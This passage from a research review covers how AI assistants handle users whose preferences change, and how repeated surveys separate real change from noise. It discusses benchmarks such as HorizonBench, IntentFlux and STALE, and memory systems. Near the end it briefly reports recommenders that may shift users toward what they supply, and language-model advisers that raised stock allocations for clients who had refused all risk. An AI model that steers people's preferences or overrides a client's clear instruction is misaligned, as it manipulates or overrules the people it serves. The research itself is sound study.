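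The PRISM test also does not include the case that motivates selective forgetting, a user who changes in one respect and stays the same in others. The test completely inverted each affected user's ratings, so the change was partial only in that other users kept their preferences.

A small simulation in the same paper shows the effect of exploration more directly. Ten users choose repeatedly from the same ten candidates, and all their preferences are inverted at once. The greedy system scored 0.711, below random choice at 0.776, because it kept picking the candidates it had ranked highest before the change and learned nothing about the others. *PEARL* scored 0.848 and a standard bandit 0.795. On PRISM, the greedy system did better than random choice because new responses kept appearing, which gave it some variety without deliberate exploration.

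The experimenters constructed every change of preference in these studies, and how they did so affects which methods look good. A full inversion turns the old favourite into the worst option, so the system's errors are large and immediate. In real life, a favourite may only slip to second place. It would still earn fairly good ratings, the errors would barely rise, and a method that explores only after unusual errors could miss the change. Real choices are also less uniform. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained models on people's repeated choices, and the models' accuracy fell over time in three of four settings for a subset of participants.

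## Language-model assistants whose users change their minds

Developers can correct an outdated reward model by training it on newer choices. Retraining a chat assistant can update the general expectations in its weights, such as how people usually like to be answered when they are upset, but much of its information about a particular user is in the conversation history or a memory built from it. If a user states a preference in March and changes her mind in June, the March statement stays in the assistant's input unless someone removes it.

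Old passages in the history directly affect later answers. *Lost with a Map* (2026) blocked eight models from using the passage where a relevant value first appeared. Accuracy fell from 47–61 per cent to 20–24 per cent, while blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference. Swapping in a passage with a different value made the models favour that value. The models could still access both current values and those that later messages had replaced. An assistant that weighs all this evidence as if the user had never changed makes the same mistake as the filter with a switching chance of zero.

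### How HorizonBench tests for an unstated change

People often mention a change in their lives without saying how it has affected what they want. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether assistants can infer the new preference in such cases. A program first sets what each of 360 simulated users prefers and when those preferences change. Language models then write six months of conversations to match. The researchers therefore know each user's true preferences throughout, which they could not know from real conversations.

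Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate the researchers chose after a 13-week study of real people. When an event does change them, two to five related preferences take clearly different values. A short conversation mentions the event but not the new values. Later conversations may express a new preference, but in some histories the event is the only evidence of the change.

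One simulated user runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she asks the assistant for comfort and responds warmly to stories and imagery. By the end of November, after a fire at the restaurant, a community effort to rebuild it and a national heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. In December, the day before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The model has to choose among five replies that all suit the situation: a story, some questions to reflect on, a list of quick tips, a few sentences of sympathy, and a three-step plan, which is the correct choice because it fits her current preference.

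The story is one of the answer choices because it would have been right in September. When the history contains the old preference, one of the four wrong answers reflects it. A model that spread its errors evenly would pick that answer in 25 per cent of its errors. A higher share suggests that the model found the old preference but failed to update it.

Li and colleagues gave each candidate question to five models that could not see the full history, to remove questions that a model could answer without it. They kept only the 4,245 of 45,006 questions that all five models got wrong. The preference had changed in 59 per cent of these. The histories average about 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a 400-page book.

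### What the models chose

Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and ten scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. On average, the models chose the old preference in 29.2 per cent of their errors, and every model did so in more than 25 per cent. Every model also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

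The table shows these averages as percentages, along with results for several variations. The middle three rows use the questions for which o3, an OpenAI model, wrote the histories. The last two rows use separate sets of questions.

| Test | Correct, unchanged preferences | Correct, changed preferences | Errors choosing the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 27.9 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
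| o3 questions, original wording | 28.9 | 26.0 | 38.2 |
| Same, with preferences stated outright | 29.0 | 27.2 | 49.7 |
| Same, with preferences only hinted at | 28.6 | 25.0 | 58.8 |
| Short histories | 31.4 | 25.7 | 47.7 |
| Milder filter | 40.3 | 37.9 | 54.3 |

In the short histories, the user last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks, instead of at least 30 days earlier. This helped models with questions about unchanged preferences but not with questions about changed ones, and the gap between the two kinds of question widened to 5.7 points. If models were only losing track of old conversations, the more recent mention should have helped with both. However, these histories still averaged 95,000 tokens, and only 233 of the 1,778 questions involved a change.

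The rewording results are harder to explain. Stating preferences more clearly raised the share of errors in which the assistant chose the old preference, but so did stating them less clearly. Li and colleagues suggest that clear wording makes the old preference more prominent, while vague wording hides the new one. Both explanations may be right, but the rewriting itself could also have had an effect.

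### How much of the error the old preference explains

The filter selects questions for which a reader without the full history would find some wrong answer more appealing than the right one. A model can therefore score below chance even on preferences that never changed, as GPT-5 did with 15.4 per cent. For the same reason, the best score of 52.8 per cent does not estimate how often an assistant would be right in ordinary use.

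The filter does not seem to have caused the models' tendency to choose old preferences, though. The milder version kept questions that at least three of the five models got wrong. Accuracy was much higher, but the gap was still 2.5 points, and models chose the old preference in more than half of their errors. Li and colleagues did not report results for unfiltered questions.

A more serious objection is that the average effect is small. About 75 per cent of answers about changed preferences were wrong. If 29.2 per cent of those wrong answers chose the old preference, rather than 25 per cent, the difference is about three answers in every hundred. Models also got most questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of their errors had some other cause.

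The share of errors that chose the old preference also varied widely between the three models that wrote the histories. It was 38.2 per cent on o3's questions, but 25.7 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 24.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Flash's, about what evenly spread errors would give. Questions by the latter two models make up 77 per cent of the benchmark. The gap between changed and unchanged preferences was similar for all three, at 2.5 to 2.9 points. But that gap compares different questions, so, like the drift gap, it can reflect differences in difficulty as well as the effect of the change.

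Even where models favour the old preference, they may do so because the history mentions it, whether or not it was ever true of the user. The other wrong answers are contrasts made up by a language model and may never have come up in conversation. But the number of mentions alone cannot explain the errors. The new preference accounts for about two thirds of the mentions of the two preferences, yet on questions from two of the three generators, models did worse when it was mentioned more often than the old one. They were right about 21 per cent of the time in those cases, against 29 and 34 per cent when the old preference was mentioned more often.

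Other experiments show that some models can answer with an old value after it has been replaced. *When Context Changes* (2026) reports a test in which the conversation includes an explicit statement that an old value no longer applies. A Qwen model gave the old value 14.8 per cent of the time, rising to 36.7 per cent when that statement was moved closer to the question. GPT-4o never gave the old value. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models read lists in which the same item repeatedly received new values, and their errors tended to be earlier values of that item. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that, in all 39 models tested, old information disrupted recall of new information more than new information disrupted recall of old. Over 97 per cent of the wrong answers gave no sign of uncertainty.

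A model can therefore return an old value without forming any belief about what a person wants. To distinguish the two explanations, HorizonBench would need a wrong answer option that appears in the history as someone else's preference.

Keeping the old preference may not always be a mistake. Only 15 per cent of life events in the generator change anything, so a cautious reader might wait for more evidence. Li and colleagues checked 60 questions with human annotators, who saw the old preference and the conversation about the event. The majority chose the intended new preference in 87 per cent of cases, and in 83 per cent of those where the event was the only evidence. But the annotators did not have to find the event among months of conversation, and being asked what the user was like after the event may have suggested to them that something had changed.

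The 25 models were right only 30 per cent of the time on the 42 questions where all three annotators agreed with the intended answer, so ambiguity explains little of their low accuracy.

### Only the relevant conversations, and one added sentence

The most informative experiment tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions drawn from all three generators. Li and colleagues kept only the conversations in each history that expressed the old preference, the conversation about the life event, and any later conversations that expressed the new preference. This cut the typical input from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they also added one sentence to the conversation about the event, so that the user stated the new preference there.

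| Input | GPT-6 Astra: correct | GPT-6 Astra: chose the old preference | Gemini 4 Argon: correct | Gemini 4 Argon: chose the old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Same, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Removing more than 95 per cent of the text did not help either model, so finding the relevant conversations was not their main difficulty. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon, though the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide (14.5 to 29.5 points and 3 to 19 points, respectively).

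This comparison comes much closer to measuring the stale-prior cost than the 2.7-point gap does, because the version with the added sentence serves as a refitted reference.

The added sentence might have helped only because it named the right answer or drew attention to the event. To check, Li and colleagues tested two other sentences on 195 of the questions. One conveyed the new preference without using the words that name it, and the other said that the user had cleared out an email inbox after the event. GPT-6 Astra gained 16.9 points with the paraphrase and lost half a point with the irrelevant sentence, so it benefited from being told about the change.

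The result is weaker for Gemini 4 Argon, which gained 6.7 points from the paraphrase and 4.6 from the irrelevant sentence about email. Stating the change directly improved its accuracy on these questions by 10.3 points, so the irrelevant sentence produced a gain almost half as large. Perhaps a second mention of the event was enough to change the model's answers, but with so few questions the difference could also be chance.

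Both newer models favoured the old preference much more strongly than the earlier 25 did on average. With the full history, the old preference accounted for 41 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's errors and 53 per cent of Gemini 4 Argon's. A model that uses the history well can rule out answers that never applied to the user, which may leave the old preference as the main remaining mistake. If so, the old preference's share of errors could rise as models improve, even while total errors fall.

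### When users revise an explicit request

In many conversations, users do say what has changed. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models then follow the latest version of a request. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks with existing graders into conversations in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. At the end, the user asks for the answer without repeating the requirements. Suppose a user asks for a program in Java, changes the language to Python, asks for rounded results, and then withdraws the rounding. The assistant should write a Python program that does not round. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade.

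The researchers compared these conversations with a single message that contained the final request. On 125 tasks, the eight models tested gave fully correct answers 58 to 64 per cent of the time from the single message. The rate was 18 to 26 per cent after the hardest conversations and 29 to 45 per cent after even the easiest, which typically contained one or two outdated items.

These percentages include 42 tasks on summarising or describing data, where full marks are very hard to get. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got full marks on those tasks, even from the single message. On the other 83 tasks, its fully correct answers fell from 79 to 33.

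Longer conversations might cause errors even if the user revises nothing. To control for length, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the complete final request in the first message and then had the user confirm repeatedly that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as the ones with revisions. The table gives average scores with partial credit, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Number of tasks | Single message | Same length, no revisions | With revisions |
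|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.600 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Maths | 21 | 0.952 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Database queries | 21 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.571 |
| Describing tables | 24 | 0.499 | 0.497 | 0.219 |
| Summaries | 18 | 0.294 | 0.321 | 0.188 |
| Tool calls | 21 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| All | 125 | 0.778 | 0.734 | 0.469 |

Overall, conversation length accounts for only 0.044 of the 0.309 drop. The exception is maths, where long conversations without revisions caused just as large a drop as those with them.

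But the control gives the model all the requirements at once, whereas the other conversations introduce some of them gradually. Some of the remaining loss could come from having to piece the request together, even if no requirement were outdated. A stricter control would introduce the final requirements one by one and never revise them.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tests these effects separately. It also starts from tasks with automatic graders, and its simulated users reveal details gradually, correct earlier details or move on to a related task. When a conversation included two changes of each kind, all nine models did worse on maths problems than when they received the task in a single message. GPT 5.5's score, for example, fell from 99 to 80.5 per cent.

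Corrections caused little of this decline. In maths, GPT 5.5 scored 97 per cent after two corrections, 96 when the details arrived gradually, and 87.5 after two changes of task. On database queries, changes of task again lowered scores the most, by 15 points, compared with 3 for corrections. On web searches, scores fell the most when details arrived gradually, by 19 points. The small effect of corrections in maths agrees with IntentFlux, where revisions did no harm beyond the effect of length, although the two studies tested different models.

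When a user changes task, some of the earlier details still apply. Someone who asks for a restaurant in Brooklyn and then wants to book a table still wants the restaurant to be in Brooklyn. The kitchen robot in the experiment by Ghose and colleagues had a similar problem with ingredients it had already fetched. GPT 5.1 described the user's current request correctly 96 per cent of the time after two corrections, but only 82 per cent of the time after two changes of task.

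A few of this study's results are weak evidence of how well agents track what users want. On software repairs, the scores of GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by looking through files. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points on the same tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 lost none.

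IntentFlux scores also do not directly measure how often models use outdated requirements. Zhang and colleagues inspected individual conversations and found that agents often dropped withdrawn requirements correctly. A common error in tool calls was to notice the revision but put the new value in the wrong field.

### Recognising a change and acting on it

An assistant can fail to detect that a user's preference has changed, or it can detect the change and still answer according to the old preference. Telling the assistant what the user currently wants should correct only the first kind of failure. The table gives four models' scores, in per cent, before and after researchers told them the user's current preference. The last column gives each model's score when it receives the final request in a single message.

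| Study and model | Model has to work out what is current | Researchers supply it | Single message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 27.0 | 49.0 | not applicable |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | 58.0 | 69.0 | not applicable |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B | 36.7 | 54.9 | 77.8 |
| Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5 on database queries after changes of task | 65 | 75 | 80 |

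In IntentFlux, supplying the true final request recovered 18.2 of the 41.1 points lost. The full conversation was still in the model's input, so the remaining loss may come from outdated requirements, from conclusions the model had already drawn from them, or from the length of the conversation. In a separate test with live tools, restating the request at the end removed the loss in partial-credit scores, which fell from 0.697 to 0.594 without the restatement and were 0.720 with it. The share of tasks completed in full was 19 per cent in all three cases.

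GPT-6 Astra answered about half of the HorizonBench questions incorrectly even after the user had stated the new preference. Some of the answer options may not clearly express the preference they were meant to express. But when the same model read each option alone, it identified the intended preference 82 per cent of the time, so unclear wording leaves many errors unexplained. In nearly half of its errors, the model chose the old preference. However, the user had stated the change in an earlier conversation, so the model still had to connect it to the final question.

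*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates recognising a change from acting on it by asking about the same change in several ways. In one example, a user cycles to work and later mentions having broken a leg. One question asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. Another asks for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". A third asks for a commuting plan and mentions neither cycling nor the injury.

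The best ordinary model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 55.2 per cent of the time overall. When both statements concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, it answered 92 per cent of the direct questions correctly. It gave suitable advice in 71 per cent of cases, but rejected the false assumption that nothing had changed in only 30 per cent. When the change affected the old fact indirectly, as with the broken leg, these figures fell to 69, 55 and 14 per cent. A model that correctly answers a direct question about a change may therefore still accept the old fact when a user or another program relies on it.

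In some of these cases, the person's circumstances have changed but their preferences may not have. Someone with a broken leg may still love cycling and will probably want to ride again in a few months, so an assistant should stop suggesting it for now without deleting the preference. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by keeping a user's preference valid and changing only the situation. The eight models it tested often applied the preference in situations where they should have set it aside, which shows that an assistant can make this mistake even with up-to-date information about what the user likes.

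*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that order deliveries, book travel and arrange visits to local businesses for 56 simulated users. The users' preferences appear in scattered conversations and purchases, and some change between tasks. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 50 per cent of the tasks. Even when given the users' true preferences, the best model families reached only 51 to 53 per cent. These scores combine changed and unchanged preferences, so they are evidence that agents have trouble applying preferences in general.

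### Retrieval and memory as remedies

A year of conversations may not fit into a model's input, so many assistants search the history for passages relevant to the current question. This works poorly when the evidence of a change is a life event. A question about how to prepare for a debate shares few words with a conversation about a restaurant fire, and the user's old request for stories matches the question much more closely. *PACMI* (2026), which proposes a way to track which memories depend on one another, points out that an outdated memory can remain highly relevant to a question, so a search can still return it.

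Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten messages, chosen by matching words, by similarity of meaning or by date. Every method lowered the accuracy of all five models they tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1 per cent to between 40 and 43 per cent. With these selections, 37 to 47 per cent of errors across the models were choices of the old preference. Word matching found the conversation about the life event for 18.5 per cent of the questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size would have. Ten messages is a very small selection from more than 4,000, and a search that returned more might reduce accuracy less.

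They also tried Mem0, a system that builds up a store of memories as conversations arrive. With GPT-4.1 answering the questions, accuracy was 19.9 per cent, compared with 19.3 per cent with the full history. Both figures are close to guessing, so we can learn little from this test about whether Mem0 would help a more capable model. In a better test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote notes from the relevant conversations and then answered from the notes. They were told to record any preference that had changed. Their accuracy fell to 21.5 and 42 per cent respectively, well below what they achieved by reading the conversations. A model that doesn't infer the change while taking notes cannot recover it from the notes later.

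In Chen and colleagues' tests, the effect of memory depended on the model. They conclude that most models did worse with memory than with the full history. Searching stored records did worse than the full history in 17 of 27 configurations, but the results for notes kept by the model itself were more mixed. These notes raised the average score in 14 configurations, mostly those with low or middling scores, and lowered it for the six best. A shorter input may help a weak model but leave out details that a strong one could have used.

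An assistant can also find the new information and still answer wrongly. LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested, retrieved evidence of the change for 77.5 per cent of the questions that mentioned the old situation. But the outdated memory was usually at the top of the results, and when the question assumed that nothing had changed, LightMem answered wrongly 99 per cent of the time even when it had retrieved the new evidence. The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. It usually found the related old memory then, but marked it for updating in only 3.3 per cent of those cases.

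The researchers' own system, CUPMEM, checks old memories whenever new information arrives. It then keeps each one, replaces it, marks it as outdated or treats the current situation as unknown. It also checks memories on related topics, so news of a broken leg can affect a memory about commuting. CUPMEM raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, from 8.7 per cent without a memory system to 68 per cent. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false assumptions. On requests for practical advice, CUPMEM scored 32 and 43 per cent, below Gemini 3.1 Pro without a memory system.

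Every scenario in *STALE* contains a change, so a system would not be penalised for being too quick to declare memories outdated. With real users, such a system would discard preferences that people still had. CUPMEM would also need a test on unchanged preferences, like the 41 per cent of HorizonBench questions where nothing has changed.

Zhang and colleagues tested assistants on requests that users revise within one conversation. Two systems that compress the conversation history scored 0.354 and 0.392, against 0.367 with no compression. A summary can preserve both an old requirement and its replacement without making clear which one applies. Their own system, StateForge, updates a list of current requirements after every message and removes any conclusions that depended on withdrawn ones. It scored 0.467. In a later comparison with similar amounts of computation, having the model recap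 the conversation did about as well as StateForge, at 0.441 against 0.428. The benefit may come mostly from restating the request before answering, however the system does it.

Training can also improve how models handle updates. *Supersede* (2026) reports that agents can read updates but fail to maintain them in a memory of limited size, and that neither a larger model nor a larger memory fixes this. Training a small model on such cases nearly doubled its accuracy on new ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to work out the current requirements as part of its reasoning, which raised its score on revised requests from 0.296 to 0.461. Its score on requests given in a single message fell from 0.745 to 0.718.

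## Repeated surveys of the same people

Researchers invented most of the preference changes described so far, either by programming them into simulated users or by relabelling existing data. They have to ask the same people the same questions more than once to learn how often real people's preferences change and how much of the apparent change is noise.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 of these choices, and consecutive sessions were about two days apart. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the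 results cover only those 404. The 132 who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days to do so on average.

The same six scenarios appeared twice in every session. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions each time so that participants wouldn't recognise a scenario.

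Response stability is the share of times a person gives their usual answer to the same scenario. Someone who picks patient A in eight out of ten showings has a stability of 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often in the harder scenarios. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) had found similar rates of 10 to 18 per cent for controversial scenarios, in two experiments with 30 and 82 people.

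This measure ignores the order of the answers. A person who picks A in eight sessions and then B in two has a stability of 0.8, and so does a person who picks B only in the first and fourth of ten sessions. The first record looks more like a change of mind, and the second looks more like noise.

Model stability compares whole sets of answers. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to all 60 choices. They then had each pair of session models predict 10,000 random comparisons, and corrected the rate of agreement for chance:

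model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 85 per cent of comparisons and would agree on 50 per cent by chance, their stability is 0.7. Two models of a person who never changed would still disagree somewhat, because each is based on 60 partly noisy answers. A decline in agreement as the time between sessions grows is therefore better evidence of change than the level of agreement. Agreement did decline, but only slightly, with a correlation of −0.12.

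Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers are not just random noise, because they were more common in scenarios a person found difficult and among people who weighed more features. But fixed preferences would also produce more changed answers in difficult scenarios, because choices between patients with close scores flip more often even if the scores stay the same. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone whose scores for two patients differ by 3 picks the higher-scoring patient 95 per cent of the time, but only 62 per cent of the time if the scores differ by 0.5.

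### Who became harder to predict

The researchers split participants at the median of each measure, which put 147 people in the group that was stable on both and 153 in the group that was unstable on both. When they trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, the error rate was 0.16 higher on average for the unstable group than for the stable group. For a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 0.05. This pooled model made more errors than the individual networks in every group, so its smaller gap is not evidence of robustness.

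The gap of 0.16 also does not measure how much error comes from a model being outdated. If a person departs from their usual answer one time in five, a model that always predicts the usual answer will be wrong one time in five, even if that usual answer never changes.

To test whether error grows with time, Keswani and colleagues trained a network on one session and tested it on all the later ones. For the least stable group, error rose with the number of choices since training when the training session was the first, third or fourth. The result for the second session narrowly missed statistical significance.

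In a further regression on networks trained on the first session, a tenfold increase in the number of choices since training raised the error rate by about 2.8 percentage points in the least stable group and 1.4 in the most stable, assuming the regression used natural logarithms. The two groups' error rates started about 10 points apart, so most of the extra error for unstable people was present from the start, and the passing of time added little over these few days.

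Some of that growth in error may come from fatigue rather than new preferences, since tired participants could have answered more erratically in later sessions. The two groups with steady answers came to rely more on the feature they already cared about most, either because they had refined their views or because they wanted to finish sooner.

Another result is weaker evidence of change than it appears. In the least stable group, the total shift in how much weight people gave each feature rose steeply from session to session, with a correlation of 0.74. But this total adds up the shifts between consecutive sessions, so it can never fall, and it would rise even if the weights only fluctuated around fixed values.

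### Using repeats to measure noise

People are unlikely to change their minds about kidney allocation within a 22-minute session. If they give different answers to the same scenario in one session, the differences are mostly noise, and their frequency gives a baseline for comparing answers from different sessions.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose people contradict themselves on 10 per cent of scenarios within a session, and on 18 per cent when the two answers come from sessions a week apart. Let c be the share of underlying preferences that reversed during the week. A preference that stayed the same still yields two different answers 10 per cent of the time, while one that reversed yields different answers 90 per cent of the time. So

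0.18 = 0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × c,

which gives c = 0.10. Out of 100 scenarios, 90 preferences stayed the same and produced 9 contradictions, and 10 reversed and produced another 9. Half of the changed answers came from people who hadn't changed their minds.

The kidney study has the repeats needed for this calculation, but Keswani and colleagues combine them all into one stability figure, without a separate rate for repeats within a session. We therefore don't know how much of their 6 to 20 per cent is change.

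The baseline can also be wrong. Participants who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which makes the noise look smaller and the change look larger. A bad mood can last through one session and be gone by the next, so the calculation would count it as a change. A third session helps with moods, because only a lasting change should still be there.

Over longer periods, researchers have to estimate the noise from separate data. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a United States survey that asked people in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they would take. Among 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, 41 per cent gave a different answer the second time, though only 7.5 per cent moved two or more levels on the four-level scale. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47. The financial crisis fell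 between the interviews, so some people had good reason to change their answer.

A separate study retested people after six months with no crisis in between. The correlation between their two answers was 0.57 for one question about financial risk and averaged 0.68 for similar measures. If the spread of answers stays the same, the variance of the change between two answers is proportional to one minus their correlation, which is 0.53 for the two-year survey and 0.43 or 0.32 for the six-month retest. Bakshi and colleagues treat all change in the retest as noise and estimate that noise accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the two-year changes. The true share could be lower, because some people may have really changed within the six months.

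Noise can also look like a change in preferences when the questions differ in form. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) brings together 323 experiments that compared people's direct choices between options with the values they placed on them. People often seem to prefer one option when choosing and another when pricing. Once the analysis allows for noisy decisions and for the average preference in each group, the choices look largely consistent with stable preferences.

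Sometimes there may be no preference to measure. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at people who had rated the same chatbot exchange more than once in PRISM, the dataset behind *PEARL*'s main test. One person rated a routine exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which ratings of identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion, 14 to people forming one on the spot, and only one to a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

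That breakdown depends on the researchers' reading of each exchange, and it covers only ratings that had already proved inconsistent. Still, if a model predicts 50 for the greeting and the person rates it 100, the error doesn't come from a missed change of preference, and retraining the model on the newest rating would only fit it to more noise.

### Everyday preferences before and after an event

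The dataset that Li and colleagues released with HorizonBench covers months, whereas the kidney study covers days and the financial survey covers years. Its preferences are also closer to those an assistant has to predict. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys and gave 83,024 ratings. Each time, they rated 52 everyday preferences, such as for spicy food, crowds or following a plan, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they expected to do in the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those. Two weeks later, they reported whether it had happened and rated the six again.

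Li and colleagues counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5 per cent met this criterion (95 per cent confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9). The ratings that moved shifted by 3.64 points on average. The rate depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 69.6 per cent of events at one point to 6.6 per cent at four.

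These figures describe what happened after events, but ratings also move by chance. The table shows how often at least two of the six ratings would move three points or more in two weeks by chance alone, assuming each is equally likely to move that far and moves independently of the others.

| Chance that one rating moves three points or more | Chance that two or more of six do |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
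| 10% | 11% |
| 13% | 18% |

Noise would explain little of the result at 5 per cent, but could explain all of it at 13 per cent. As a rough comparison, about one person in six in the Berlin part of the six-month retest moved three points or more on the question about financial risk. The figure for everyday preferences over two weeks may well be lower, because the retest used an eleven-point scale and a much longer gap.

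Large moves in the ratings tended to occur together, which suggests that independent chance does not fully explain them. If it did, the qualifying events would have an average of 2.2 ratings that moved, but Li and colleagues found 2.6. Events that affect several related preferences could explain the difference, as could a few participants who answered carelessly.

The data for a better comparison exist. Some planned events fell through or were delayed, but participants were still due to rate the linked preferences again. Li and colleagues left those cases out of their estimate and do not report how often the ratings changed in them. Cancelled plans are an imperfect control, since a cancelled holiday can itself change how someone feels about travel. The 52 regular ratings offer another comparison, because people gave them at every survey regardless of what had happened. Without such a baseline,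 17.5 per cent is the rate of large changes after events, and the share that the events caused is unknown.

It is also unclear how long the changes lasted, because the estimate uses only the first ratings after each event, even though later surveys asked about the same preferences. The participants were an unusual group. All but one were aged 18 to 39, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training, where rating things is part of the job. Their ratings may be steadier than other people's, or they may have learned to get through a survey quickly.

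### Lasting change or a different context

People can also answer a repeated question differently because their circumstances have changed, as with the student whose choice of building depends on the weather. If she goes to the library on 90 per cent of wet days and 30 per cent of dry days, she goes there on 78 per cent of days in a month when four days in five are wet, and on 42 per cent when one day in five is wet.

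To find out whether her rule has changed, a researcher has to compare wet days with wet days and dry days with dry days. If her wet-day share falls from 90 to 40 per cent, the weather can't explain the drop. A model needs the same comparison to determine whether to update its predictions for all days or only account for the weather.

People's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Ghafouri and colleagues examined harm ratings in a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which the same people had rated differently worded requests with the same meaning. About 17 per cent of these ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. If a survey's wording changed between rounds, differences like these could look like changes over time.

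Keswani and colleagues kept the wording and the scenarios the same, so changes in either cannot explain why people's answers changed. They could not control how tired or rushed participants were, or what else participants had been thinking about that day. Researchers can record some of these conditions but never all of them, so evidence of a lasting change is more convincing when people give the new answer on several later occasions.

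### Which preference a model should follow

Even when people's preferences have clearly changed, the change doesn't show which preference a model should follow. The kidney study gives two possible explanations for why some people came to rely on fewer features. They may have been tired, in which case their earlier, more careful choices represent them better. Or they may have learned what mattered to them by making many choices, in which case their later choices do. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which is true from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

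There is a case for following the later preference by default. People are entitled to change their minds, and an assistant that holds them to an old view because it looks more careful is overruling them. Son and colleagues favor later preferences by giving more weight to recent choices. This works well when someone's preference has really changed, but when they have just had a bad day, the assistant should give their newest answer less weight.

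A stronger objection applies when the system may have caused the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that interacting with AI may change people's preferences. If a recommender gradually leads someone to want what it is good at supplying, scoring it against the later preference rewards it for that influence. But scoring against the earlier preference would also penalise a system that had helped someone discover a taste they were glad to have.

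A third option is to follow the preference the person would endorse after some thought. This handles tiredness and unwanted influence better than following the preference from either date, but nobody can observe it directly, and whoever estimates it may replace the person's view with their own. Bakshi and colleagues found an example when they tested financial advice from seven language models. When a note warned the models that answers about risk were unreliable, they raised the average recommended share of stocks from 4 to 22 per cent for clients who had said they would take no risk at all. That may be a correction for a client who ticked the wrong box, but it ignores a clear instruction from a client who meant it.

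In the same study, asking the client about a changed answer worked better than warning the models about noise. The models advised a client whose answer had moved one level since last time. In one version the client, if asked, said the new answer was a mistake, and in the other said it was deliberate. Without asking, the models moved the recommended stock share by 33.5 percentage points in both cases. The warning about noise cut the move after a mistaken answer to 17.8 points, but it also halved the response to a deliberate change. One clarifying question cut the move after a mistaken answer to 1.9 points and kept the full response to a deliberate change. However, the replies were scripted and unambiguous, and a real client may not know whether they have changed or were just in a different mood.

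The choice of standard determines which predictions count as errors. Suppose a participant weighs all eight features in the first session and picks patient A, but by the fifth session considers only life expectancy and picks patient B. A model trained on the first session still predicts A, which is out of date if the standard is her later preference but correct if it is her earlier one. By the earlier standard, a model refitted to the fifth session would be wrong. If the standard is what she would endorse on reflection, neither session shows which choice is correct, so someone has to ask her before the prediction can be scored.

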